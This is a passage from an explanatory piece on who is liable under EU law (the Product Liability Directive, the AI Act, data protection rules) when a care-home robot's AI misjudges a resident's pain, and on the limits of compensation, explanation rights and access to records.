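| Maker | If a defect in the robot caused her injury, even without fault | To a regulator; in court if the family's claim is plausible |
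| Model supplier | If its model was defective and contributed to the injury | To the maker, under the written agreement between them |
| Care provider | If it was negligent, for example in cutting checks | To inspectors; possibly to the resident or her representative |
| Paid carer | Rarely, because her employer normally pays | To her employer; a nurse also to her professional regulator |

The family could claim against both the maker and the home. Under the Product Liability Directive, the home's share of the fault does not reduce what the maker owes them, though the maker may be able to recover part of the money from the home. The model supplier must agree in writing to give the maker the information it needs to comply with the AI Act, so a supplier that did not tell the maker about a relevant update could break that agreement.

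An explanation may be harder to get than compensation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. Reducing a resident's night checks because a robot rated her as calm could be such a decision. The right covers emotion recognition and the other uses on the Act's separate list, but not systems that are high-risk only as medical devices. A family might therefore have less right to an explanation if the resident's robot was sold as a medical pain detector than if it was sold to recognise moods.

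The law can also leave harm uncompensated. If the resident recovers fully after a dentist treats the abscess, her main loss is three days of pain. The directive leaves compensation for pain and suffering to national law, and a small award may not be worth the cost of suing. The problem is worse in terminal care, where a patient may spend her last days in pain that a carer could have relieved. Because she would have died anyway, her relatives may struggle to show a physical injury that the law will compensate, even though the harm was serious.

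Death can make it harder to get the records as well. EU data protection law gives a living resident the right to a copy of her personal data, and someone authorised to act for her can request it. The law does not cover the data of people who have died, although some countries have their own rules. A court can still order disclosure if her heirs bring a plausible claim, but they may need the records to discover that they have one. By then the home may have deleted the logs, which it can do after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer.

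Regulators can sometimes act before a family sues. Under the European Union's amended rules, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about an AI system through the market regulator, which can request them from the maker or the care home. This could help a resident who has no relatives, but someone would first have to suspect a problem.
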